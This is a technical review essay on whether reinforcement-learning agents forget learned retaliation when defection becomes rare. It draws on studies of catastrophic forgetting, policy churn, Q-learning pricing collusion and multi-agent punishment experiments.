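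Each remaining transition led to a state where no other remaining transition started, so the network used that state's value in its update targets but no longer corrected it. Panahi and colleagues compared these values with the returns the original agent had gone on to earn, and the estimates diverged over the last 7,000 updates. They write that values without corrections are "shifted by generalization" from the states still in training.

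A second network had the same number of transitions leading to the same states. Each of its transitions covered ten steps and ended where the next began, so the network also updated every value it used in a target. Its estimates became accurate, as did those of a network that kept all the data and one trained directly on the actual returns. Ten-step transitions also rely less on estimated values, which may explain part of the stability.

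A cooperating agent's after-defection values would probably drift less severely than the uncorrected values in Pinball. Those values fed back into the targets, so an error in one estimate could enlarge errors in others, which could then enlarge the first. After a round of mutual cooperation, the agent is again in a state that follows cooperation, and it keeps correcting the values of such states. The after-defection values don't enter any target until a partner defects, so the feedback loop that magnified errors in Pinball is absent.

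### Preferred actions that keep flipping

A retaliatory response might also come and go many times during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured the share of states in which a single update changes the action that a network rates best. The share was about 9% for one deep Q-learning agent and 6% for a quite different one, both tested on 15 Atari games. More than 50 practitioners had guessed how many updates it would take to change the best-rated action in 10% of states, and their median guess was 1,000. At the measured rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preference in each state about a million times, on average.

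Churn continued after performance levelled off. Late in training, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update, even in Pong, where the agent was arguably already playing perfectly. Neither holding the training data fixed nor replacing the moving targets with actual returns made much difference, but making the trainable part of the network linear greatly reduced churn. In a small game called Catch, where the researchers could compare methods directly, churn was most closely associated with using a function approximator, such as a neural network.

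Much of this churn is harmless. When a game character is falling, for example, several actions may all do nothing, and agents with high churn can play very well. Schaul and colleagues found less churn with a learning rule that widens the gap between the best action and the rest. An agent that rates retaliation at 15 and cooperation at 12 is therefore less exposed to churn than one with a gap of 0.1, though how much less depends on how noisy the updates are.

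Schaul and colleagues measured churn on states in the replay buffer, where later data can correct a bad change, but not on states that had disappeared from the data. Tang and Berseth found that changes accumulate. In a simplified version of Breakout, a network's values moved further from their older values as the number of updates between them grew, and the preferred action changed in a larger share of states. A response without fresh data could therefore drift away from its old value as well as fluctuate around it.

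Their penalty on changes outside the training batch reduced both measures and often improved scores. With PPO networks four times the usual width, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant averaged 4,917 with the penalty and 3,014 without it. The higher scores show that the penalty helps in situations the agent keeps meeting, but they are weak evidence that it would preserve a response to a situation that has disappeared.

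Churn may also produce some of the missing defections. Schaul and colleagues set the exploration rate to zero after a short initial phase, and in many games the agents still learned well because their changing preferences made them try different actions. A deep Q-learner that has stopped exploring could therefore still occasionally defect against a cooperating partner, when an update briefly raises its value for defecting above its value for cooperating. If this happens often enough, researchers can't assume that an exploration rate of zero has removed defections from the data.

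### Skills that last, and skills that come back

Some agents keep old skills through long training. *ASH* (2026) took the final version of an agent that had learned to play Pokémon Emerald and restarted it from the beginning of the game. In four attempts of 1.3 million steps each, it reached the early milestones faster than in its original run and showed no sign of catastrophic forgetting. This is probably because much of what a player learns early, such as how to move around and fight, stays in use later. Retaliation does not stay in use in a population where everyone cooperates.

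When Nolle and colleagues reversed the order of the parking tasks so that agents began with parallel parking, those agents did worse at the other three tasks than agents that had begun with perpendicular parking. One interpretation is that the first task left a lasting bias in addition to any skill it taught. A history of defection might similarly affect how an agent learns to cooperate, even after the agent has forgotten how to retaliate.

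#### Relearning after repeated practice

Behaviour that looks lost may be easy to restore. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) reports on image-recognition networks trained on a growing set of tasks, returning to the earlier ones at each stage. Each time a network returned to a task, it had forgotten less and needed less retraining to recover, until it forgot almost nothing of the first task. Interference was worst when the second task was first introduced.

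This suggests that retaliation is easiest to forget in experiments with a single switch from defection to cooperation. A population that goes through several outbreaks of defection might retain retaliation better after each one. However, the image tasks had fixed correct answers, and learning is harder for a network that learns from its own changing estimates.

Reinforcement learning results are less encouraging. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) trained agents alternately on Cart-Pole and a game called Catcher. Ordinary agents learned Cart-Pole at the start, but after training on Catcher, relearning it was very hard or impossible, although they could learn either task well from scratch. Agents whose weights had slower-changing components to hold older information relearned Cart-Pole quickly every time.

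*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents on a series of Atari games and then returned them to the same games. On each return to a game, they fell further behind a baseline trained on that game alone, even with a modified network meant to preserve their ability to learn. The exceptions were two games that an agent can master in a single visit. Any head start from earlier practice was too small to make up for the interference from the other games.

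#### Recovering a skill without new experience

In Nijjer's experiments, the retraining method could determine whether an agent recovered a lost skill. He froze each agent's model of the environment and retrained only the actor, using SimpleCrossing situations that the model generated. One version of the actor learned to copy the quarter of its own attempts that the model scored highest. It recovered the skill in all three runs, after 2,000, 3,500 and 7,500 updates, with no new steps in the real environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same frozen model failed in all three runs after 20,000 updates. One run reached 0.84 and then fell back to 0.38.

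The same idea would also be useful in the checkpoint test. If an agent no longer retaliates, a researcher could train a copy of it and a fresh agent on identical after-defection data and count the updates each needs before it retaliates reliably. If the old agent needed far fewer updates, that would suggest its network still held something useful, even though the agent no longer acted on it. If it needed more, its long period of cooperation would have left it less able to learn retaliation than an agent that had never learned it.

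### What changes when the danger is a partner

These experiments show that networks can lose a response to a situation they no longer encounter, but they are a poor guide to how fast agents would lose retaliation. An agent learning a new way to park makes large prediction errors at first, which change its weights a lot, whereas two agents that already cooperate have no new task to learn. But the situations after cooperation and after defection may be more alike than two parking tasks, which could increase interference. Graham says the relationship between task similarity and forgetting is still unquantified in reinforcement learning, so there is no established rate to apply to retaliation.

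The edge of a hill also doesn't move, so an agent is wrong to stop avoiding it, and a permanent store of old falls remains accurate. Partners, however, can change their behavior, so a fear model trained on a permanent store of defections would probably preserve retaliation even after forgiving became the better response.

On the hill, an agent that forgets falls within about 50 moves, which lowers its reward and adds new evidence to the buffer. An agent that has lost retaliation still earns 3 in every round for as long as its partner cooperates. Its own moves don't take it into the after-defection state, so the loss doesn't lower its reward or generate the experience that would correct it. A researcher watching the reward curve would notice the hill agent's relapse almost immediately but could miss the loss of retaliation entirely.

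Once the partner does defect, it earns 4 instead of 3, and if it is still learning it will probably defect again. The agent then sees plenty of defection, but it may no longer be able to relearn retaliation from it. The hill agent can relearn exactly what it knew before, whereas the former retaliator now faces a partner that has learned to exploit it. Against a partner that always defects, always defecting earns as much as tit-for-tat. Unless some partners still respond to punishment by cooperating, even an agent that relearns quickly may learn only to defect.

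## Tests on frozen pricing algorithms

Economists have run something close to the checkpoint test on pairs of agents that set prices for rival firms. Many of these pairs learn to charge high prices. Researchers disagree about whether punishment keeps the prices high, which matters here because agents that never learned to punish had no retaliation to lose.

### Two firms and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment in every period. Each unit costs a firm 1 to make. Firm 1's sales are

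q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. If the firms met only once, each would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223. At this competitive price neither firm gains by changing its own price. If they maximised their joint profit, they would charge the monopoly price of about 1.925 and earn 0.337 each. Charging a high price therefore corresponds to cooperation, undercutting to defection, and cutting the price in reply to retaliation.

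A Q-learner sets each firm's price, choosing from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Its state is the pair of prices the firms last set, so there are 225 states and its table has 3,375 entries. The learning rate is 0.15 and the discount factor is 0.95. In the version that Calvano and colleagues study most closely, the exploration rate after t periods is e^(−0.000004t), so it falls from 100% at the start to 14% after 500,000 periods and 2% after a million. Training ends when neither agent's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Over 1,000 runs, the agents' profits ended on average 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

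### The forced price cut

To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues held the final strategies fixed and forced one agent to undercut for a single period. When both agents charge 1.78, a common outcome, each earns 0.322, while an agent that cuts its price to 1.62 earns 0.354 in that period. In the tests, the rival responded by dropping its price to about 1.54 on average, regardless of the size of the cut, and in most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the agent that undercut lost more during the recovery than it had gained from the cut.

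Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment. They point out that after a small cut, both agents lowered their prices further in the next period, which would be odd for a system that was only returning to its resting point. Agents also responded with deeper price cuts under the learning settings that produced higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same duopoly for two million periods each, then switched off learning and exploration. On a collusion index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67. After a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the cut lost money in 946. Calvano and colleagues had described the same effect.

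Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps the rival. The rival still cut its price in 960 pairs, from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices recovered as before. They note that Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same duopoly. An agent could in principle punish any departure from the usual price, so the result doesn't rule out punishment. But because agents also cut prices after a rival raises its price, a price cut in reply is weak evidence that an agent is responding to defection.

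The return to high prices is weak evidence too. Two frozen agents choose their next prices from their last prices alone, so each of the 225 states always leads to the same next state, and every sequence must eventually repeat. In each of 914 pairs, all 225 states led to the same final prices or the same repeating cycle, so the pair had to recover from any disturbance. Across all the pairs, prices returned after 99.2% of forced deviations, in about 5 periods on average. Pairs with random tables returned 70.4% of the time and took about 14 periods.

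However, real punishment can also produce prices that always recover. In the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Two such players return to mutual cooperation from any state within two rounds. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who defects once gains 1 and then loses 2 in the next round, when both defect. This deters any player who values the next round more than half as much as the present one.

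#### Unfamiliar partners

Each agent also played against a scripted partner that started at a cooperative price and would switch permanently to the competitive price if undercut. Of the 2,048 agents, 77% undercut it within four periods. This tests whether an agent avoids provoking a punisher, not whether it punishes. The test may also overlap with the forced price rise, because the starting prices would often differ from those the agent had settled on with its own partner, and an agent that charges a low price in any unfamiliar state would undercut immediately.

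When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when the agents' original pairs had settled on the same price. Calvano and colleagues had re-matched agents in a similar way but let them keep learning. The average profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original training time.

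An index of 0.134 corresponds to a price of about 1.53, so the re-matched agents could still charge low prices, but they had no shared way to return to high ones. The collapse is therefore better evidence about how agents restore cooperation than about whether they have lost retaliation.

#### A deviation that pays

If one agent is frozen, its replies are a fixed part of the other agent's environment, so a researcher can calculate the best strategy against it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that this strategy earned 17.5% more on average than the one the agent had learned. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response. In the forced-cut test, the cheater returns to its learned strategy after one period and goes through the price war that follows, whereas a strategy designed to exploit the partner can keep deviating if that earns more.

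This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who report that both agents played best responses at their usual prices in about half of the runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only a single price change followed by a return to the learned strategy. Calvano and colleagues describe solving linear equations, which fits this reading, because allowing the best choice in every later period would make the equations nonlinear. Longer training also narrows the gap. In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, the best deviation gained 10.4%.

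The agents could have punished more effectively with the same tables. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two rules by hand that fit in the same tables, one that punishes for as long as the rival undercuts and one that punishes forever. They conclude that prices stay high because the agents stop exploring and never try the deviations that would be profitable.

### What agents learn before exploration fades

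Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute both the weak deterrence and the collapse with new partners to narrowing exploration. As the algorithms make fewer random choices, they mostly visit states near the pair's usual prices. Table entries for other states keep their initial values or reflect only a few samples.

Under Calvano and colleagues' schedule, most of an agent's chance visits to a particular entry happen early. Such a visit requires both agents to pick particular prices at random in one period and that agent to pick a particular price at random in the next, so its probability is proportional to the cube of the exploration rate. Each entry gets about 20 such visits in total, and 95% of them fall in the first 250,000 periods, when each agent is still choosing at random at least 37% of the time. Much of an agent's evidence about unusual states therefore comes from a rival that was behaving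 largely at random.

Calvano and colleagues set each price's initial table entry to the discounted profit from charging that price against a rival that picks all prices equally often. With their demand function, the highest entry in all 225 states is the one for a price of about 1.58. An agent that had learned nothing about undercutting would therefore respond to a cut by lowering its own price from 1.78 to 1.58, which an observer could easily mistake for punishment.

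Trained agents charge prices close to this default in unfamiliar situations, averaging about 1.54 after a forced price cut and 1.53 with a new partner. The remaining difference could come from the middle of training, when rivals explore less and often charge less than a random price.

A low default price would also explain much of the evidence for punishment. After a small cut, both agents would drop to the default, which is below the price the cheater had just charged. They would do the same after a price rise. Because the drop is larger from a higher starting price, the pairs with the highest profits would appear to punish most harshly.

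Results with finer price grids support the same conclusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the price range and the two million periods but gave the agents more prices. The collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. On the two finest grids, nearly every pair ended at the same level, close to the index of 0.24 that corresponds to a price of 1.58. These agents had between one million and eight million table entries to fill, so if they started from the same kind of initial values, they probably never learned to do better than the best price against a random rival. Calvano and colleagues, who trained until strategies stopped changing, still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices.

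Trained pairs recover faster and more reliably than random ones, which the default alone can't explain. Training must have shaped some of their behaviour at unusual prices. Individual tables are also irregular, with preferred prices that jump from one state to the next. Calvano and colleagues found that the strategies looked almost flat, at fairly competitive prices, only when averaged over many runs.

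### The case for real punishment

In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reaffirm that agents that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. One of their main arguments is that if punishment sustains high prices, agents with a low discount factor, which give little weight to future profits, should compete. In the 2020 simulations, lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 cut the profit gain from 85% to 16%.

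But patience can also prolong high prices without any punishment. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied Q-learners that can't see past prices and so can't respond to a price cut in the next period. They prove that these agents end up at the competitive outcome almost all the time if they keep exploring a little indefinitely. But the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises, so very patient agents can keep prices high throughout a long simulation. The result covers markets where the cheaper firm wins every customer, which isn't the case in Calvano and colleagues' duopoly. Agents without memory earned only slightly more than the competitive profit in that duopoly, which suggests that responding to past prices does help sustain high ones.

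In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) describe the trained agents as following a simple penal code, a scheme devised by the economist Dilip Abreu. Each player's deviation triggers a set sequence of punishments, and no player can gain by departing from the scheme at any point. Sivachandran and Paleja assume this in their model based on the 2020 results, so their description isn't independent evidence that the agents punish.

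Their experiments are more informative. During training, they penalised each agent according to how differently it behaved after a rival's defection and after cooperation. Collusion fell substantially, which suggests that this difference had helped sustain it. But their method also directly steers agents towards the competitive outcome, and it would penalise a low default price just as it would deliberate punishment.

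The measure they use, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between an agent's action probabilities after defection and after cooperation. It equals 0 if the probabilities are the same in both cases and 1 if the agent never takes the same action in both. Recording it throughout training would show when the agent's response to defection grew or faded, which could also help in studying erosion.

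Freezing an agent can also hide a defence that depends on continued learning. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) shows that Q-learners without memory can protect themselves from exploitation by learning to stop cooperating. A frozen-policy test finds no stored punishment in these agents, but while they are learning, they stop cooperating with a partner that exploits them for long enough.

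### Strategies in a smaller game

The prisoner's dilemma avoids the problem of thinly sampled tables. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained similar Q-learners on a version with only four states and two actions, so they could read each agent's strategy from its eight table entries. They compared these strategies with estimates of the strategies people use.

When the future mattered enough and mutual cooperation paid well, people mostly used tit-for-tat or grim trigger, which starts by cooperating but never cooperates again after a defection. Algorithms with a fixed partner also learned tit-for-tat, but more often learned win-stay, lose-shift or a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift. The latter cooperates only after both players have defected, so two agents using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.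 After cooperating, each agent defects in the next round whatever its partner did, so its defection isn't retaliation.

Algorithms with a fixed partner hardly ever learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues attribute its absence from their duopoly to exploration, because one random defection would trap both agents in punishment until they happened to explore their way out at the same time. But when Kasberger and colleagues switched algorithms between partners within groups of ten, grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy, although cooperation was rarer overall. Whether agents learn to resume cooperation after punishing a defection therefore depends partly on how they are matched during training.

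Keeping the exploration rate at 5% or more throughout training made win-shift, lose-shift less common. Unconditional cooperation and win-stay, lose-shift became more common. When accidental defections continue, some agents can therefore end up more forgiving and others more retaliatory. Kasberger and colleagues looked only at the final strategies, so some unconditional cooperators may have retaliated earlier in training.

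### Never learned or overwritten

The audit of pricing agents has the same limitation. Ordinary updates can change an entry in a lookup table while exploration continues, although interference can't erase it.

Suppose two agents under Calvano and colleagues' schedule have settled on high prices by period 1,000,000. Random exploration will still lead the rival to make any particular price cut about 300 more times. Each time, the agent updates the value of its usual reply, but it will try any particular alternative reply only about 0.2 times on average. It therefore keeps learning what punishment earns but learns almost nothing about what forgiveness would earn. Until exploration ends and its reply freezes, the agent will switch from punishing to another price if its estimate for punishing falls below an old estimate for that price, even if the old estimate is wrong.

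An agent that fails to deter undercutting at the end of training may never have learned to do so, or it may have learned an effective punishment by, say, period 600,000 and lost it by period 1,000,000. Researchers can't tell which happened from the final table, but they could by testing copies saved earlier in training. This would take little effort, since Calvano and colleagues needed only a few seconds of computing time to train a pair of agents, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published their training code.

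A test for retaliation should force price rises as well as price cuts. If it compares a forced cut only with an undisturbed game, a low default price would look like retaliation. An agent that has learned to retaliate specifically against undercutting should lower its price more after a cut than after a rise of similar size.

#### Checkpoints of neural pricing agents

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested checkpoints of neural network agents in the same duopoly. The agents learned by soft actor-critic and could choose any price within the range. Frick trained 100 pairs for 50,000 periods. At each checkpoint, copies of the agents played with learning switched off. They played 50 periods to let prices settle, then 100 more that began with a forced price cut by one agent. The table gives the share of cuts that were unprofitable.

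| Training periods | Cuts that did not pay | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% | 35–49% |
| 20,000 | 32% | 26–39% |
| 30,000 | 29% | 23–36% |
| 40,000 | 31% | 24–38% |
| 50,000 | 36% | 30–43% |

The early fall may not reflect a loss of retaliation, because prices were still close to the competitive level at 10,000 periods. A firm gains little by undercutting from there, so a cut can fail to pay even without punishment. The later rise from 29% to 36% is small enough to be chance. The figures are also totals for all agents, so some agents could have lost punishment while others learned it.

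In the runs where the forced price cut was unprofitable at the end of training, the rival lowered its price for one period, and both prices then rose back gradually. In one run that Frick examined closely, prices returned to high levels after small deviations but ended up near the competitive price after larger ones. These networks had therefore learned a response that depended on the size of the deviation, whereas most of the audited lookup tables returned to the same prices from every state.

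The learning method also affected whether agents punished. PPO reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, but its agents charged high prices unconditionally. Frick doesn't report checkpoints for PPO, so it isn't clear whether those agents ever learned to punish.

Frick also ran longer simulations with soft actor-critic. Agents that had learned to punish by 50,000 periods tended to keep doing so until identical experiences had filled the replay buffer. Frick mentions this in a single sentence and gives no figures, so how often or how quickly agents stopped punishing is unknown. But the timing fits the idea that old data from after defections protects retaliation. If the buffer contained only identical cooperative experiences, this would suggest that agents lost retaliation through interference rather than unlearning.

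## Multi-agent training runs in which agents learned to punish

Experiments with larger populations of neural-network agents provide more data than Frick's brief remark about pricing agents. In several of them, agents learned to punish, misbehaviour became rare, and training continued. The researchers were studying how punishment produces cooperation, so any evidence about the loss of retaliation comes from measurements made for that purpose.

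### Retaliation that stayed in use

The partner-selection runs by Anastassacos and colleagues are the clearest case of retaliation lasting while cooperation spread. Across 14 runs, the number of tit-for-tat agents peaked around episode 15,000, well after mutual cooperation had become the most common outcome.

These agents kept meeting defectors. In every round each agent picks a partner, who cannot refuse, so a cooperator that avoids picking defectors can still be picked by one. If 5% of agents defected in their last game, recent defectors make about 5% of the picks, and each agent they pick has a chance to retaliate. Agents also picked partners at random 10% of the time, and those that meant to cooperate defected by accident in 2.5% of their moves. Because the buffers held only the latest episode, old data about defectors could not have sustained retaliation for long.

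An agent in these runs sees its partner's last move, even if that move was against a different agent, so it often retaliates for defections against others. One accidental defection can therefore give several agents training data from the after-defection state, if they all play the defector next.

Retaliating increased an agent's reward by 1 in that round, but other agents then chose it less often as a partner. Unconditional cooperators avoided this loss of partners and earned the most while tit-for-tat was spreading. Most agents still kept retaliating, so the fact that retaliation persisted here does not show that it increased their overall reward.

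The number of unconditional cooperators rose somewhat as defectors disappeared. Some of them may have been former retaliators, but counts of strategies in a population can't show what happened to individual agents.

Anastassacos and colleagues also varied the exploration rate. With more exploration, the population went through the same phases faster but ended up less cooperative. With less exploration, it never became cooperative, even in runs twice as long, so starting with low exploration can't test what happens when defections run out. A better test would be to train agents at the usual 5% exploration rate until cooperation had settled, then stop exploration and keep counting strategies for another 15,000 episodes. Until someone runs that test, these results show only that retaliation can last while agents still use it.

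### Why punishments become rarer

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) made punishment a separate action, as in the norms game. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, look for berries in a small two-dimensional world. Berries come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, further berries are worth only 1 point each to that agent.

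In some populations the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats it is marked by a change of colour that the other agents can see but it can't. Every agent has a beam that takes 20 points from its user and 35 from its target. If the target is marked, the user receives those 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears.

Eating a poisonous berry harms only the eater, so it isn't a defection against a partner. The learning problem is similar, though, because agents have to keep a punishing response to a situation that successful punishment makes rare. The question of unlearning is also simpler here, because hitting a marked player always earns 15 points, whether or not it deters anyone. An agent that ignored a marked player right in front of it could not have learned from experience that punishing was no longer rewarded. It might reasonably ignore a distant one, since four berries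 are worth more than 15 points and a skilled forager misses more berries during a chase.

Successful punishments rose steeply at first and then fell, while agents ate fewer and fewer taboo berries. Köster and colleagues interpret the rise as agents getting better at punishing and the fall as agents learning to obey. But agents could also have been gradually losing the punishment response during the fall. The study recorded how much time agents spent marked, and dividing that time by the number of taboo berries eaten would give a rough average wait before punishment. If that wait lengthened late in training, agents might have been losing the response, though they might also have been farther apart or busier eating.

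Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, found the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. Their 2023 preprint describes populations of five agents that play ten rounds per episode and decide after each round whether to punish. In direct punishment, an agent punishes its own partner, while in third-party punishment it punishes an agent from a game it did not play in. The punisher loses 10 points and the target loses 3, but the punisher gets 12 back if the target had defected, for a net gain of 2.

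In another version, the punisher got back only 7, for a net loss of 3. Those agents never learned to punish, and cooperation failed, even when agents could choose partners by reputation and punishing a defector improved the punisher's reputation. At the end of training, an agent that never learned to punish would look just like one that had lost retaliation.

In averages over 20 repeats of 2,000 episodes, direct punishment with the net gain developed in stages. Agents often punished cooperators until about episode 140, then quickly learned to punish only defectors. Cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. By episode 475, punishment had fallen to the lowest level of any version, and cooperation had levelled off slightly below the level reached with third-party punishment.

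Dasgupta and Musolesi attribute this lower level to the drop in punishment, which they say reduced the pressure on the remaining defectors. But punishment would drop anyway if there were fewer defections to punish. Their explanation works only if agents had also become less likely to punish a given defection, which would be a loss of retaliation.

The quantities they recorded are enough to check this. For direct punishment, the probability that an agent punishes a defection is

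share of occasions on which agents punish × share of punishments that hit defectors / share of moves that are defections

If agents punish on 9% of occasions, 80% of those punishments hit defectors, and 10% of moves are defections, the probability that a defection is punished is 0.09 × 0.8 / 0.1, or 72%. If punishment later falls to 4% of occasions and defection to 5% of moves, with the same accuracy, the probability is 64%. Punishments would have more than halved, but mostly because there were fewer defections to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi report the three inputs to this calculation separately.

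Their populations with direct punishment and random pairing also showed small fluctuations in cooperation after about episode 750, with punishment moving in the opposite direction. They infer a cycle in which cooperation rises, free-riding follows, and punishment restores cooperation. This resembles the cycles that can begin with neutral drift in evolving populations, except that here punishment returned quickly, so the agents must have either kept the response or relearned it fast. However, cycles that peak at different times in different repeats partly cancel when averaged, so the curves for single runs would be better evidence.

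### Agents that start punishing the innocent

An agent can remain willing to punish but forget whom to punish. Köster and colleagues' agents first learned to stop firing at unmarked players, since each such shot loses the agent 20 points and earns nothing. Some populations with one taboo later relapsed and often fired at unmarked players. None of the populations with a second taboo, on a harmless berry, relapsed.

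In the relapse, agents punished less accurately. A test that recorded only whether they punish violators might miss this, although the group loses 55 points for each shot at an unmarked player and 20 for each shot at a marked one. Köster and colleagues note that this kind of instability is common in deep reinforcement learning. They don't settle the cause, and they leave open the possibility that extra practice had consolidated accurate punishment in the populations with two taboos.

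Those populations had more violations to practise on early in training. But later in training they ate fewer taboo berries in total than populations with one taboo, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. They therefore can't have stayed accurate because they kept seeing more violations, so the early practice is a more likely reason.

Agents may also lose their restraint towards unmarked players. Once they almost never fire at them, they get almost no new evidence that doing so carries a 20-point penalty. Policy-gradient updates for an action shrink as its probability falls, so if training on other situations gradually made firing at unmarked players more likely, little would counteract it. Agents would relearn restraint only after they had begun firing at these players more often. This would produce relapses followed by recoveries, which researchers could look for in individual populations.

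Dasgupta and Musolesi's third-party punishers also seemed to become less accurate. Early on, they had the highest share of punishments that targeted defectors, but this share fell as cooperation rose. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so fast that agents saw too few examples of rewarded punishment to learn from.

Some of this fall would occur even if the agents' judgement never changed. Suppose agents always punish 95% of defectors and 5% of cooperators. When half of all moves are defections, 95% of their punishments hit defectors. When 5% of moves are defections, only half do, because there are so many more cooperators to punish by mistake. Exploration adds to these mistakes. The punishing network never explored less than 20% of the time, and half of its random choices were to punish. But direct punishers explored just as much, and Dasgupta and Musolesi report that these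 agents learned to punish defectors in nearly all cases, so exploration alone doesn't account for the difference between the two.

Direct punishers also had more practice, since defection stayed common for about 350 episodes before cooperation took over. So in both experiments, the populations with more violations early in training punished more accurately later. The comparison is cleaner in the berry world, where the second taboo was the only difference between populations. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment, the third-party populations also saw reputations when deciding whether to cooperate, while the direct-punishment populations did not. Still, the results suggest that a population that reaches cooperation very quickly may not learn to punish well.

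### What to punish when nobody misbehaves

In these experiments the designers decided what counted as a violation. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) instead had agents learn this from one another in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. They anticipated that the agents might lose this knowledge once violations became rare.

The agents played two games. In the berry game, 16 agents can replant berries in any of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. The population therefore does best by settling on one colour, but planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so a grey agent is probably free-riding. In the cleaning game, apples grow only if agents concentrate on removing one of two kinds of pollution. Agents in both games can zap each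 other. A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. If the target is zapped again within 50 steps, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for a while.

Each agent has a classifier, a separate network that learns from every zap in the population to predict whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at. An agent gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier puts the probability of punishment at 50% or more, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when the probability is lower.

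Once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, the classifier receives no more examples of it. Vinitsky and colleagues feared that this would cause catastrophic forgetting, so they stopped training the classifier partway through, after 50 million steps in the cleaning game. The rest of the agent kept learning. In both games, the frozen classifier's predictions still matched the agents' zaps fairly well until training ended. This suggests that the agents kept punishing much the same behaviour, but because they earned a bonus for doing so, it isn't evidence that they would have continued without one.

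Freezing the classifier didn't guarantee lasting cooperation either. Vinitsky and colleagues report that one run of the berry game fell back into complete free-riding after the first 100 million steps. Testing saved copies of those agents could show whether they stopped punishing free-riders before or after free-riding returned.

#### Two explanations for a collapse

When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning in the cleaning game, the agents' total reward, averaged over ten runs, rose sharply and then fell quickly. They could not establish why, but they offer two explanations. The classifier may have lost its ability to recognise free-riding, or agents may have kept zapping cooperators by accident, which trained the classifier to label cooperation as punishable.

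The way they trained the classifier makes the second explanation quite plausible. Its training gives zapped and unzapped agents equal total weight, however few zaps there are. Suppose agents zap 10% of the free-riders they could hit and 1% of the cooperators. If half the population is free-riding, about 9% of zapped agents and 52% of unzapped agents are cooperators. The classifier's best prediction for a cooperator is then

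0.09 / (0.09 + 0.52) ≈ 15%

This is well below the 50% at which the agent earns a bonus for zapping. The table shows what happens as free-riding disappears if agents keep zapping each group at the same rates.

| Free-riders in the population | Cooperators among zapped agents | Cooperators among unzapped agents | Prediction for a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 52% | 15% |
| 1% | 91% | 99% | 48% |
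| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With no free-riders left, the prediction for a cooperator settles at the threshold, and any small error can push it over. The agent would then earn 1 point for zapping a cooperator, the same as for eating an apple. This calculation doesn't assume that the classifier forgets free-riding. When 1% of the population still free-rides, the classifier's best prediction for a free-rider is about 91%.

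Forgetting could still have happened, either alone or together with misdirected punishment. Total reward falls in both cases, so researchers could instead tell them apart by showing the same images of free-riders and cooperators to classifiers saved at different points in training. Falling predictions for free-riders would point to forgetting, while rising predictions for cooperators would point to misdirected punishment.

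Of the results in these experiments, this collapse comes closest to a population losing retaliation because defection had disappeared. But the agents may no longer have known whom to punish, possibly because of new data.

### Measuring the response to a violation

Vinitsky and colleagues needed a measure of punishment that did not depend on how common free-riding was. They could learn little from the total number of zaps. Agents with classifiers zapped about as often as ordinary agents in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, and all the agents also zapped rivals to get at food.

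They therefore estimated the probability that an agent of each colour gets zapped:

P(zapped | colour) = P(colour | zapped) × P(zapped) / P(colour)

Throughout training in the berry game, they compared grey agents with agents of the dominant colour to measure punishment of free-riding. They also compared agents of the second most common colour with agents of the dominant one to measure punishment for planting the wrong berry. They conclude that their agents punished deviation more than agents without the classifier did.

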